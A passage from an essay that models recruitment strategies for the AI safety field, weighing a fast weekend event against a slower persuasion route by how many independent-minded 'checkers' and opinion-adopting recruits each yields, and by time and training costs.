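Urgency matters less than recruiters might expect. Suppose recruits are useful from the day they agree until it is too late to influence advanced AI, and the slow route delays them all by three months. The threshold then rises from about six adopters to seven with five years left, nine with two years left, and 14 with one year left. With six months left, the slow route is never better. If a slower method took a year, the threshold would be 11 with five years left, and the method would have no advantage with only two. Kairos and Constellation think AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work, which would especially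 shorten the time researchers are useful.

The value of a checker depends on the job. If the field needs people to run events or write code within an agreed project, the two kinds of recruit may be about equally useful, and the weekend is better because it produces 310 recruits to the slow route's 153. If the job is choosing a research agenda, an adopter might add nothing, or do harm if others mistake his adopted opinion for an independent one. The slow route would then be better as long as its cost was less than six times the weekend's.

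Kairos and Constellation make two observations that make checkers look more valuable. They see smaller returns from extra researchers outside the top 10% of talent, and they say programme managers and similar generalists, whom the field badly lacks, need strong inside views to spot opportunities. Buck Shlegeris had wanted operations staff to feel free to trust researchers on the largest questions, so people in the field disagree about how many jobs an adopter can do well.

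The comparison changes again if training places are scarce. Each MATS fellow in summer 2026 received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, as well as housing, meals and travel. Giving just the stipend and computing budget to all 310 weekend recruits would cost about $8.4 million. If the programme had only 100 places and filled them at random from those who agreed, the weekend would supply about 10 checkers and 90 adopters, while the slow route would supply about 39 checkers and 61 adopters. The slow route would then be better if a checker is worth more than one adopter.

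An organiser could combine the two routes by holding the weekend first and then spending the next three months only on students who hadn't agreed. If the weekend accounts for a third of the slow route's cost, and she follows up with every undecided student, her budget covers 420 students and recruits 76 checkers and 118 adopters. The threshold falls from 6.2 adopters to 3.6. If she could recognise the undecided checkers and follow up only with them, she could reach 649 students and recruit 117 checkers and 182 adopters, and the threshold would be 1.1. She would have to go back to the students who argued with her, and they would have to be willing to come.
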